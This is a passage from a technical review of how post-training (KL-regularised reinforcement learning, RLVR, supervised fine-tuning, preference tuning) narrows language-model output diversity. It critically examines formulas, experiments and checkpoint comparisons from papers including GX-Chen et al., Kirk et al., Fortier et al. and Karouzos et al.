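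A weak penalty is one such setting. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers that start out equally likely makes the higher-scoring one more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. A gap of 0.0023 makes it 10 times as likely. A learned reward model might score two wordings of the same answer within 0.0023 of each other, but probably not two different answers. The scale of the rewards matters as much as β, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on *p** as dividing β by ten.

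The penalty also determines which peak is highest. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, an answer with a reward of 0.75 was 6.7 times as likely under the reference distribution as an answer with a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the two will be equally likely at β = 0.132, and that the higher-reward answer will be more likely only below that value. In the simulation, the higher-reward answer became the more likely one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

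GX-Chen and colleagues' other case is RLVR, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer gets 0. Suppose a reference model is wrong half the time, gives one correct solution 45% of the time and gives another 5% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy is almost never wrong and gives the two correct solutions about 90% and 10% of the time. Entropy falls from 0.86 to 0.33 nats, but the ratio between the correct solutions stays 9 to 1.

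Whether this is collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, so one that preserves the reference model's imbalance doesn't qualify. They show that equal rewards won't correct an existing imbalance, but not that the optimum narrows the range of correct answers, so the paper's title is too strong for this case.

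They also reject a popular explanation that blames the direction of the KL divergence. Textbooks describe KL(p ‖ target) as "mode seeking", but this holds only when the model is too simple to represent every peak, and a language model is very flexible. Reversing the penalty to KL(p_ref ‖ p) produces a different optimum,

p*(y) = β · p_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example with A at 0.6, this penalty moves A to 0.85 instead of 0.92. Tied rewards again leave the ratios unchanged.

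### Why non-zero probability is not enough

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train one model to insert subtle errors into mathematical solutions and another to catch them. The second model would learn little if the first kept making the same mistake. Both models have a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards them for spreading out their outputs. The researchers prove in an appendix that the optimum gives every output a probability above zero, and present this as avoiding mode collapse.

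The lemma is correct. The exponential of a finite reward is always positive, so multiplying it by a positive reference probability gives a positive result. But in the example with A at 0.6, lowering β to 0.001 reduces B's probability to about 10^−44, so nobody will ever sample B and the entropy is practically zero. Rounding aside, a softmax gives every token a positive probability, so even the model that gave Janus nearly identical replies assigned a positive probability to every possible output.

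A lower bound is more informative than a guarantee of positivity. Since *Z* cannot exceed exp(R_max/β), where *R_max* is the highest reward,

p*(y) ≥ p_ref(y) · exp(−[R_max − R(y)] / β)

For B, this guarantees at least 5% at β = 0.05 and almost nothing at β = 0.001. The KL penalty preserves an alternative answer only if its reward is within a few multiples of β of the highest reward.

The entropy bonus gives more protection. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for a bonus with weight η:

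p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(R(y) / (β+η))

Raising the reference distribution to a power below one flattens it. With β and η both at 0.05, A's probability ends at 0.77 instead of 0.92, and when the rewards are equal, the 60/40 split becomes 55/45. But the flattening applies to all text, so it also makes nonsense more likely.

### Reward without a penalty

Without a penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the answer with the highest reward. If several answers tie, every way of dividing the probability among them is optimal. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that the learning process can still put all the probability on one of them.

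They analyse a simplified learner that picks from a list of outcomes, with a separate adjustable score for each, and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. An outcome's advantage *a* is its reward minus the current average reward. The ratio between two outcomes then changes at the rate

d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability because the learner gets feedback only on what it produces. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gets more reinforcement, so its probability grows relative to the other's.

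For example, suppose a learner gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time and a wrong answer 50% of the time. A's share of the correct answers starts at 60%. Solving the equations shows that this share rises to 83% by the time errors have fallen to 1%, and to 93% when errors reach 0.1%, although the two answers always earn the same reward.

Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable and the growth exponential, but neither claim holds in general. In the example, the drift slows as the errors disappear, because the advantages shrink with them. If every outcome earns the same reward from the start, all the advantages are zero and the equation predicts no drift. They also say that the equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties, but adding either one changes the objective. A KL penalty pushes the probabilities of two equally good answers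 back towards their original ratio, though a weak penalty may do so very slowly.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues fits this account of learning better than it fits their own formula. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally if the format was right. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs settled on a single number. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favoured. The formula predicts that 1 and 2 will keep their original ratio, so it cannot explain the runs that settled on 2. Sampling noise probably gave one number an early lead, which training amplified while the model was still making format errors.

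Both teams propose changing the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of rarer good answers just enough to cancel their lower reference probability, so that the optimum gives every answer above a quality threshold the same probability. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

The results on open-ended chat prompts were less clear. The best version produced 4.6 functionally different answers per prompt, against 4.0 for both the starting model and GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Its embedding diversity was no higher than GRPO's, and both were lower than the starting model's. This may be because the method equalises probability across individual texts rather than meanings, so an idea with many wordings still gets more probability than an idea with few.

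Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which removes the advantage that common outcomes have. The result is a stable distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. On a small grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one region even with an entropy bonus, while GRPO with this correction covered all four.

The method estimates each probability by counting repeats within a group of samples. This is easy for positions on a grid, but two essays almost never match word for word. Every essay would have a count of one, so the correction would do nothing unless a separate step first grouped the essays by meaning.

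### Where real training departs from the formula

Computing the KL penalty exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, so developers estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that an estimate can be right on average and still push the model in the wrong direction.

The simplest estimate is the logarithm of *p(y)/p_ref(y)* for a sampled answer. Subtracting it from the reward gives the correct gradient if the samples come from the current model. Adding it to the loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises, gives a gradient that averages to zero, so apart from noise, the run behaves as if it had no penalty. GRPO's usual implementation adds a different estimate to the loss, and its gradient is also wrong for the stated objective. When Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, GRPO's version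 was stable, while two other incorrect versions caused instability or made training break down. A published value of β is therefore little help in predicting how much outputs will narrow unless the code is also available.

The formula also assumes that training can adjust the distribution for each prompt freely and continues until it reaches the optimum. In practice, all prompts share the same weights, so training on mathematics can change how a model tells stories. Developers also often stop training before that point. A good answer with a reference probability of one in a billion may never come up during training, so its reward would have no effect. The formula doesn't predict how fast entropy falls. For that, researchers use a separate formula based on the covariance between probability and advantage.

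### How supervised training copies narrow data

SFT needs no reward to narrow a model. It minimises the average surprise of the example responses, which splits into two parts:

−Σ_y p_data(y) ln p(y) = H(p_data) + KL(p_data ‖ p)

The entropy of the data, *H(p_data)*, is fixed, so the loss is lowest when *p* equals *p_data*, as in pretraining. If all the example responses come from one writer or one teacher model that always begins the same way, a model that matches the data has zero entropy over the opening. Data from two teacher models gives the model more variety to copy if the teachers answer differently.

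Most prompts in an SFT dataset have only one response. Under the formula, the best model gives that response a probability of 1. In practice, models still give some probability to other responses because they don't fit the data perfectly and because they generalise from similar prompts with different responses. Repeated passes over a small dataset bring the probability of the training response closer to 1.

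Filtering the examples narrows them further. Suppose a model gives answers of type A 60% of the time and type B 40% of the time, and labellers give their top rating to half of the A answers but only 5% of the B answers. If developers keep only top-rated answers, 94% of the new dataset is type A. Filtering weights each answer's probability by its chance of being kept, much as reinforcement learning weights it by exp(R/β). Training on highly rated samples, as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002, can therefore narrow a model in much the same way as RLHF.

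By the same logic, SFT on varied data should widen the outputs of a model that starts out too narrow, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it does. In its experiments, models were sometimes less diverse than the target data and sometimes more diverse, depending on the model and the dataset, and fine-tuning could bring them closer to the target in both cases. However, the entropy of the training data isn't enough to predict how a model will behave on prompts unlike those it trained on.

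### Typicality bias

Tied rewards leave the reference model's probability ratios unchanged, but human ratings may rarely produce ties. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) argues that people tend to favour familiar text, a tendency it calls typicality bias. It cites psychological research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed text to be more truthful.

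They use a base model's log-probability as a measure of familiarity and write the reward as

R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln p_ref(y)

where *R_true* is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^γ · exp(R_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes the power γ greater than one, which sharpens the reference distribution. If A and B are equally good answers with starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a γ of 2 raises A's probability to 0.69, and a γ of 10 raises it to 0.98. Among equally good answers, the effect resembles sampling whole answers at a temperature of 1/γ. A reward model that fit the raters' preferences perfectly would not remove the effect, because it would reproduce their bias.

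The researchers tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the response with the higher base-model probability more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

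This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that they do so because it is familiar. One of two equally correct responses can be clearer or better organised, and a base model may also assign higher probability to clear writing. In that case, part of α measures real quality. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports that five base models agreed with the preferred response more than half the time on four preference datasets, but this comparison has the same problem because preferred responses are often better in other ways too.

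The estimate of α also can't go directly into the formula for γ, because the test used log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the per-token average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. With β = 0.05, γ would be about 1.1, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 12.4. Even the lower figure assumes that the rewards in training have the same scale as HelpSteer's ratings. The test supports the direction of the effect but does not show that the effect accounts for most of the narrowing in real models.

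Zhang and colleagues also propose a prompting method, which gives their paper its name. A user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, for example, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that the most likely reply to a request for one joke is a stock joke, while the most likely reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set. They tested the method on creative writing with a range of models and measured diversity by embedding distance on a scale from 0 to 100.

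| Task | One answer per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

*Verbalized Sampling* reports that its full method produces 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of single requests and recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity. A tuned model can therefore still produce many of the alternatives that it rarely gives when asked for one answer. This doesn't confirm typicality bias as the cause, because asking for several answers could increase diversity regardless of what narrowed the outputs. The items in a list are also not independent samples, since the model conditions each item on the earlier ones.

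Asking for a plain list accounts for about 60% to 90% of the gain in the table, depending on the task. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities as well performed about the same as a plain list, or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, adding probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage score from 92.8% to 87.2%, but raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 92.4% to 93.8%.

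## Controlled training experiments

The formulas show how training could narrow a model's outputs, but researchers can't tell from a finished model which part of its training was responsible. To find out, they train several models that differ in one respect and compare them. The main experiments of this kind used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most used a single task.

### Supervised fine-tuning against RLHF

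Kirk and colleagues studied how RLHF changes a model that has already gone through SFT. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries and used it to tune the SFT model further with PPO and a KL penalty (β = 0.05).

They also tested best-of-N sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This method uses the reward model without training the language model further, so it helps separate the effect of the raters' preferences from that of reinforcement learning. Selection also narrows outputs, but picking the best of 16 can make a summary at most 16 times as likely as it was in a single draw. RLHF has no such limit. At the optimum for β = 0.05, a reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds between two summaries by 55.

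To judge quality, the researchers had GPT-4 compare each summary with a reference. RLHF beat SFT on Reddit posts and also on news articles, which neither model had trained on. Best-of-16 beat both. RLHF came first in a second set of tests, on instruction following.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that RLHF generalises better than SFT. RLHF scored higher on unfamiliar inputs, but in summarisation the performance of all the methods fell by about the same amount when the inputs changed from Reddit posts to news articles. RLHF had a clearly smaller drop only on the hardest instruction test, where each request had several steps. On a sample of 25 news articles, human labellers preferred each model's summaries to the reference 30% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred RLHF's 24% of the time and SFT's 8%. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on GPT-4's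 margin.

The evidence on diversity is stronger. With 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, the RLHF model had much lower per-input diversity than the SFT model in both wording and embedding distance. Across-input diversity fell only slightly. The paper shows the LLaMA results as plots, but it gives exact scores for a parallel experiment on OPT, an older family of open models. These are the scores for the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters:

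| Measure | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input, distinct n-grams (EAD) | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Per-input, embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Across-input, distinct n-grams (EAD) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Across-input, embedding distance | 0.73 | 0.73 |

An EAD of 0.07 is about the lowest possible score. Sixteen identical summaries would score roughly 0.06, because only one phrase in 16 would be new. This model wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time, although the SFT model it was trained from did not. The gap in per-input diversity was large at all five OPT sizes, from 125 million parameters upwards. For this task and these models, reinforcement learning very likely caused the collapse in diversity.

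The across-input result is much less certain. Kirk and colleagues present the small drop in LLaMA as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's outputs more alike even when the prompts differ. In OPT, the gap in embedding distance was widest in the smallest model (0.63 against 0.73) and absent in the largest. In LLaMA, best-of-16 was at least as diverse across inputs as SFT on the wording and embedding metrics, so the reward model's scoring alone doesn't explain the drop.

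The choice of task also limits what the result shows. A short post has only so many good summaries, so less varied summaries may matter little to users. Instruction following covers a wider range of requests, and there the researchers saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspect this is because their metrics suit short outputs, while RLHF models write longer answers. The SFT model may also already have had low diversity, because it was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with RLHF. Further RLHF would then have had little diversity left to remove.

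Kirk and colleagues also varied the KL penalty coefficient, β, using values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Per-input diversity fell as β rose, although a stronger penalty should preserve it. Quality generally fell too. They don't explain the result, but it means a developer can't count on a higher β to restore diversity.

### Narrowing before any reward

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony and colleagues fine-tuned models under controlled conditions and measured diversity at every step of the pipeline. This let them see the effect of SFT itself, which a comparison that starts from an SFT model can't show. They measured the diversity of next-token predictions separately from the diversity of complete outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based tuning affected the two differently. A study that tracks only token entropy could therefore be misleading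 about which stage made the answers less diverse.

SFT can cause a lasting loss of output diversity in reasoning tasks. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that pass@k quickly fell as SFT raised pass@1, and that neither reinforcement learning nor self-improvement restored pass@k. The paper attributes the decline to models concentrating probability on one line of reasoning and one final answer per question.

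These results don't show whether SFT examples teach a model to be narrow or bring out a narrowness it acquired in pretraining. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues for the second explanation.

They began with existing models from the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, sampling 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts after each of three training stages (SFT, DPO and RLVR). The average cosine similarity between responses to the same prompt was already between 0.71 and 0.81 after SFT, and ended between 0.81 and 0.84. The prompts with the most similar responses after SFT nearly always had the most similar responses at later stages.

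Fortier and colleagues call the later increases modest, which is fair for OLMo 3 but not for Tülu 3. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, DPO cut the average embedding distance by about a third, from 0.29 after SFT to 0.20. The comparison excludes base models because they need different prompts, so it can't show how much variety SFT removed.

### Adding metaphors to a training set

The main experiment in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* changed the SFT data. The researchers fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1 8B on 950 examples from LIMA, a small instruction dataset that contained no requests for metaphors. They added 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]" to teach the format. None of the 30 used the test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images the researchers expected to find. They then sampled 100 metaphors per topic from the fine-tuned model at temperature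 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

The model usually described time as a river, nostalgia as a photograph, doubt as a shadow and language as a map, while its images for hope were more mixed. On average, the most common image accounted for 39% of a topic's metaphors. The SFT data contained none of these images, so the pattern must have come from elsewhere, most likely pretraining.

The team then trained new models with one extra metaphor per topic. When the extra metaphor used the model's most common image, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the outputs, but the sixth most common image reached only 1% to 12% when it was used instead. Finally, they tried food images, such as time as a sandwich and doubt as a piece of sushi. The model never learned to use these, and its most common image usually stayed the same.

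The models failed to memorise their sandwich metaphors, even though the researchers tested checkpoints from the fourteenth pass through the data. Each model had seen its metaphor 14 times by then, always after the exact prompt used in the test. These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, but full fine-tuning gave the same result, with the food images appearing in 0% of samples. The sampling settings also had little effect on which image was the favourite. Raising the temperature to 1.2 reduced the favourite's average share from 39% to 28%, but each topic kept the same favourite.

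Repetition did work in a further test on the topic of time, where the model learned the sandwich metaphor once the training data contained five to seven copies of it. Seven copies are less than 1% of the training set but about a fifth of its metaphors.

### Revealed or introduced?

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT data can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. Their repetition test contradicts this, since a few copies introduced an image the model had never used. They reply that even one copy is a strong test, because models converge on many answers that never occur in their tuning data. This is a good argument that copying is not the usual cause of convergence, but it doesn't show that SFT cannot cause it.

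All the results are consistent with a narrower conclusion, that a familiar image needs less training than an implausible one because its log-odds have to change less. Raising an image's probability from 10% to 50% increases its log-odds by 2.2, while raising it from one in a million to 50% increases them by 13.8.

The other half of the claim, that base models are already narrow, is based on prompting tests. The researchers asked three base models for metaphors using three prompts. The first was a plain prompt, "Here is a metaphor about [topic]: [topic] is". The second listed three well-known metaphors, such as life as a journey, before the request. The third put "Sure! Happy to help." before the plain prompt to imitate a chat assistant.

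Under the plain prompt, the metaphors for time varied widely. The assistant's greeting was enough to make them converge. With it, Llama-3.1 8B used a river 87% of the time, while OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B used a thief 85% and 76% of the time. Metaphors for other topics converged less. For nostalgia, the most common image accounted for 16% to 31% of the metaphors, depending on the model.

So a base model can behave much like a tuned one without any fine-tuning, at least on this task, but how narrow its outputs become depends heavily on the context. When the researchers replaced the three well-known metaphors with less conventional ones, 27% of the answers were rivers and most of the rest were spread over 26 other images. With a different set of common metaphors, 82% were rivers. Some of the variety under the plain prompt may be an artefact, because those outputs often ignored the expected format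 and the program that extracted the images could not always find them.

The favourites also changed with tuning. With the assistant's greeting, the Llama base model preferred a time machine for nostalgia, a bridge for language and light for hope. After SFT on the format examples, it preferred a photograph, a map and a compass. Only the river and the shadow remained favourites. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several competing associations, and that prompts or training data determine which one it produces. This explanation is more plausible than their headline claim, and it gives SFT a larger role.

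A simplified case shows why both explanations can be partly right. Suppose a base model treats a request as the start of one of ten equally likely kinds of document, and each kind always uses its own image. The model's entropy over images is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If tuning teaches it to write only one of those kinds, the entropy drops to zero, although the model has learned nothing new about metaphors. Pretraining had already made the image predictable within each kind of document, and tuning removed the variety between kinds, which caused the loss a user would see when sending the same request to both models.

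It is also unclear what in pretraining creates the favourites. The researchers did not analyse the pretraining data in depth, but in a preliminary check they found that an image's frequency in the data doesn't predict convergence on its own. Recent web text contains many chatbot replies, so some of what looks like a natural preference in a base model may be copied from earlier tuned models. Fortier and colleagues raise a similar possibility for Qwen3, which converged with less prompting than the other models and may have seen more instruction-style text.

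The paper's most practical claim is that changes to post-training may not be enough to fix the problem, and that more varied SFT data might not help directly. The food experiment gives some reason for optimism, because adding food images reduced the favourite's average share from 39% to 32%, even though the model never copied them. The effect was larger with full fine-tuning, where one cupcake metaphor accompanied a fall from 79% to 32% in the use of photographs as an image for nostalgia. Another common image may have filled the gap, so this doesn't prove that the outputs became more varied overall. But unusual examples can evidently make a favourite less common without replacing it. The paper acknowledges that it did not test broader changes to the SFT data, and that it covers one kind of task with one fine-tuned model.

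### Rewarding entropy during pretraining

If the favourites come from pretraining, developers could try changing that stage instead. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) trained four versions of Pythia-410M, a small open model, from scratch. Mahapatra added an entropy bonus to pretraining by subtracting λ times the entropy of the model's prediction from the usual loss.

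He compared the models' writing with human text on 24 features of style, including semicolons, bullet points and phrases such as "delve into". For each feature, he divided its frequency in the model's output by its frequency in human text, then averaged the ratios. An average of 1 should mean that the model uses these features about as often as people do. The table also gives distinct-4, the number of different four-word sequences divided by the total number, and perplexity, the exponential of the model's average surprise per token of text. A perplexity of 48 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 48 equally likely tokens.

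| λ | Average style ratio | Distance from 1 | Distinct-4 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.282 | 48.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.406 | 53.6 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 1.16 | 0.696 | 239.3 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.803 | 786.5 |

Distinct-4 rises steadily with λ, but the distance from human style falls, rises and falls again. Mahapatra concludes that weak regularisation is harmful and only strong regularisation helps, treating λ = 1 as the weak setting and λ = 5 as the best one. But in the table, the even weaker λ = 0.1 came closest to human style by far.

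With one model per setting, the zigzag could easily be due to chance. The average ratio is also a poor measure of closeness, because overused and underused features cancel out. A model that used half the features twice as often as people do and never used the other half would get a perfect score of 1.

At the recommended setting, λ = 5, perplexity is 16 times the baseline, so the model typically gives the correct next token a sixteenth of the probability that the baseline does. A model that predicts text this badly has lost much of the ability that pretraining is meant to provide, though Mahapatra interprets the higher perplexity as a sign of diversity rather than lower quality. The model's high distinct-4 score is not evidence of quality, since tokens drawn at random would score close to 1. Its texts also overlapped with each other slightly more than the unregularised model's did (Self-BLEU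 of 0.267 against 0.232).

The mild setting is more promising. At λ = 0.1, distinct-4 rose by 44% while perplexity rose by 11%, although a separate measure of repetition doubled. Mahapatra did not train these models further with SFT or preference tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether entropy added in pretraining would last through the later stages.

Mahapatra also argues that those stages are not to blame for the recognisable style of AI writing, which would make pretraining the right place to intervene. He compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found no statistically significant difference in the average style ratio. The ratio nevertheless rose in three of the four pairs, including from 2.9 to 7.0 in Mistral-7B and from 8 to 105 in OLMo-1B. The test could miss a large effect because it used only 24 features, a few of which had enormous ratios, so the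 result doesn't establish that tuning leaves style unchanged.

### Whether training has to narrow outputs

Experiments that change the data or the reward can test whether narrowing is avoidable. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, some models became more diverse during SFT, which is the clearest evidence that data can help. In the OLMo 3 family, Karouzos and colleagues found that a second round of SFT recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that an earlier round had removed. They think this is probably because the second dataset came from many sources, but they caution that retraining an already collapsed model may have its own effects.

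These changes differ in direction as well as size, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT only exposes what was already present after pretraining. However, developers may not be able to add variety to the data without changing other behaviour. An SFT dataset defines the behaviour they want, and a more varied one may include answers they don't want the model to give.

Diversity is harder to preserve in reinforcement learning, because the reward pushes the model away from its starting distribution whether or not that distribution was varied. Kirk and colleagues' experiment suggests that strengthening the KL penalty does not reliably preserve diversity. Changing the reward, as GX-Chen and colleagues did, looks more promising. They report that their method kept solution quality high, and that it also improved diversity in chemical language models, which generate molecules.

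On open-ended chat prompts, however, the gain was small and appeared in only one of their two measures of diversity.

The choice of measure also matters in creative writing. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that emotional arcs and openings collapsed despite diversity-preserving training. A method that targets emotional arcs might let some other pattern collapse, so developers would need to decide in advance which differences matter.

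Developers want some narrowing, such as the loss of wrong answers and incoherent text. But nothing in the theory requires narrowing among equally good answers, and the trials with varied data and modified rewards show that training can reduce it. None of these trials shows a model that keeps all the useful variety of its base model while matching the quality of ordinary tuning.

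## Comparisons of checkpoints from pretraining to reinforcement learning

Developers of a few open models release checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved after each training stage. Researchers have compared these on a much wider range of tasks than the controlled experiments covered. They usually treat the base model's diversity as 100% and measure how much each later stage removes. Because the base model is the standard, it matters how well it reproduces the variety of human writing.

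### Entropy calibration

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, proposed a way to check this. The average surprise per token of human text, under the model's probabilities, is the model's log loss, *L*. The average over text that the model itself writes is its entropy per token, *H*. A model is entropy calibrated if

H = L

The model's writing tends to be incoherent if *H* is higher than *L* and repetitive if *H* is lower. A calibrated but imperfect model has slightly more entropy than human writing, because its log loss is always above the entropy of human text.

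The models that Braverman and colleagues tested generated text with far too much entropy. For GPT-2, the exponential of the log loss was 23.7, while the exponential of the entropy of its generated text was 61.2, a gap of about 0.95 nats per token. Three other models also showed an increase, the best of them from 28.1 to 34.7. Entropy started close to the log loss and rose as the text got longer. During training, the context is always human text, but during generation it includes the model's own output and any mistakes in it. One odd token makes the next prediction less certain, which makes another odd token more likely.

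*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) tested whether larger models fix the problem. Cao, Valiant and Liang had base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions for up to 1,024 tokens. The error, *H* − *L*, shrank roughly as a power of model size, with an exponent of about −0.05 for both kinds of prose and −0.3 for code. A model ten times larger would have about 11% less error on prose and 50% less on code.

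Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model. It assumes that the *i*-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α, and that a generator goes off course whenever it produces a token that appeared only once in its training data. With *m* training tokens, the chance of this at each step shrinks as m^(1/α − 1). For code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33. For the stories, α is about 1.1 and the exponent is only −0.10, because more data keeps adding new rare tokens. The measured exponents roughly fit the model, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship is tentative with only three datasets.

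So later training removes some entropy that a good model of human text would not have had. But Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered entropy while raising log loss on human text, which means the tuned models gave less probability to what people actually wrote. The largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. Lowering the temperature or using top-p sampling also reduces entropy at the expense of higher log loss. Cao and colleagues prove that a calibration procedure could avoid this trade-off by adjusting each token's probability according to the expected entropy of the text that would follow, but the procedure is impractical. For an assistant, poor calibration against human stories and encyclopedia articles is not necessarily a fault, because its developers don't want it to write like a random web page.

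### Base models and their training data

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, report a seemingly opposite result, that base models produce less varied text than their training data contains. They took prefixes of three to five tokens from the training data of three open model families (OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo) and compared the models' continuations with the next two to four tokens in the data.

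The training data usually has only one continuation for each prefix, which is too few to compute diversity separately for each prefix, so Wu and Farnia used a conditional version of the Vendi score. They computed the Vendi entropy of the prefix–continuation pairs, counting two pairs as similar only if both their prefixes and continuations were similar, and subtracted the Vendi entropy of the prefixes alone. The exponential of this difference was 339 for OLMo's training data and 297, or 12% lower, for text sampled from OLMo without truncation. For Pythia and GPT-Neo, the sampled text scored about 8% lower than the training data. Always picking the most likely token lowered the score by 31% to 35% relative to the training data, but that method would reduce variety even in a perfect model.

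The gaps were much larger than the variation between repeated measurements, so they are probably real for this metric. They don't contradict the calibration results, because four tokens are too few for errors to build up. The shortfall is still odd, because a calibrated model's entropy over the first few tokens is close to its log loss, which cannot be lower than the entropy of human text. One possible explanation is that the models spread their probability over enough tokens but favour continuations that resemble each other, which would lower a similarity-based score without lowering token entropy. The result covers only fragments of text, not whole answers.

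### Thirteen Olmo 3 checkpoints

The most detailed comparison of later stages is by Karouzos and colleagues, who tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Besides the base model, there were three groups:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data consists of about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR follow, with one checkpoint per stage.
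- **Instruct** models answer directly. They go through the same kinds of stages, but their SFT data comes from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
- **RL-Zero** models go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. There are six of them, with different types of reward or lengths of training.

The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 on 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They removed the reasoning text and scored only the final answers. The table shows how the average embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

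| Group | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Instruct row, SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, not the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, and SFT on the broader data raised diversity by 24 points, which gives the −38 in the table. DPO then removed 23 points.

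Averaged over all tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective outputs to 1.8, out of a possible 16. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the score ended at 1.3. Stories started with the most variety, at 6.9 effective outputs, and ended at about 2.6. Their quality improved, however, and a language model judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

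Variety in wording often moved in the opposite direction from variety in meaning. On the story prompts, the length-adjusted n-gram score (EAD) rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model's low EAD may come from repetition within its stories, a common fault of base models at low temperatures.

Think and Instruct also differed in how often their answers contradicted each other, which embedding distance doesn't measure. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial topics, Think's answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, even though their embedding distance had fallen by 78%. Instruct's answers no longer did. Think's contradictions may reflect a range of positions or just incoherence.

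The RL-Zero models lost little diversity, but they also improved very little. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Their stories beat the base model's only half the time. Training that barely changes a model's answers will preserve their variety, so the comparison doesn't show how much diversity reinforcement learning would remove if it brought the model up to Think's accuracy.

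The type of reward may matter too. The version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while versions rewarded for working code kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a pass-or-fail test of code allows less variety. This is still a hypothesis, because there were only one or two models per reward type.

### Switching off the reasoning

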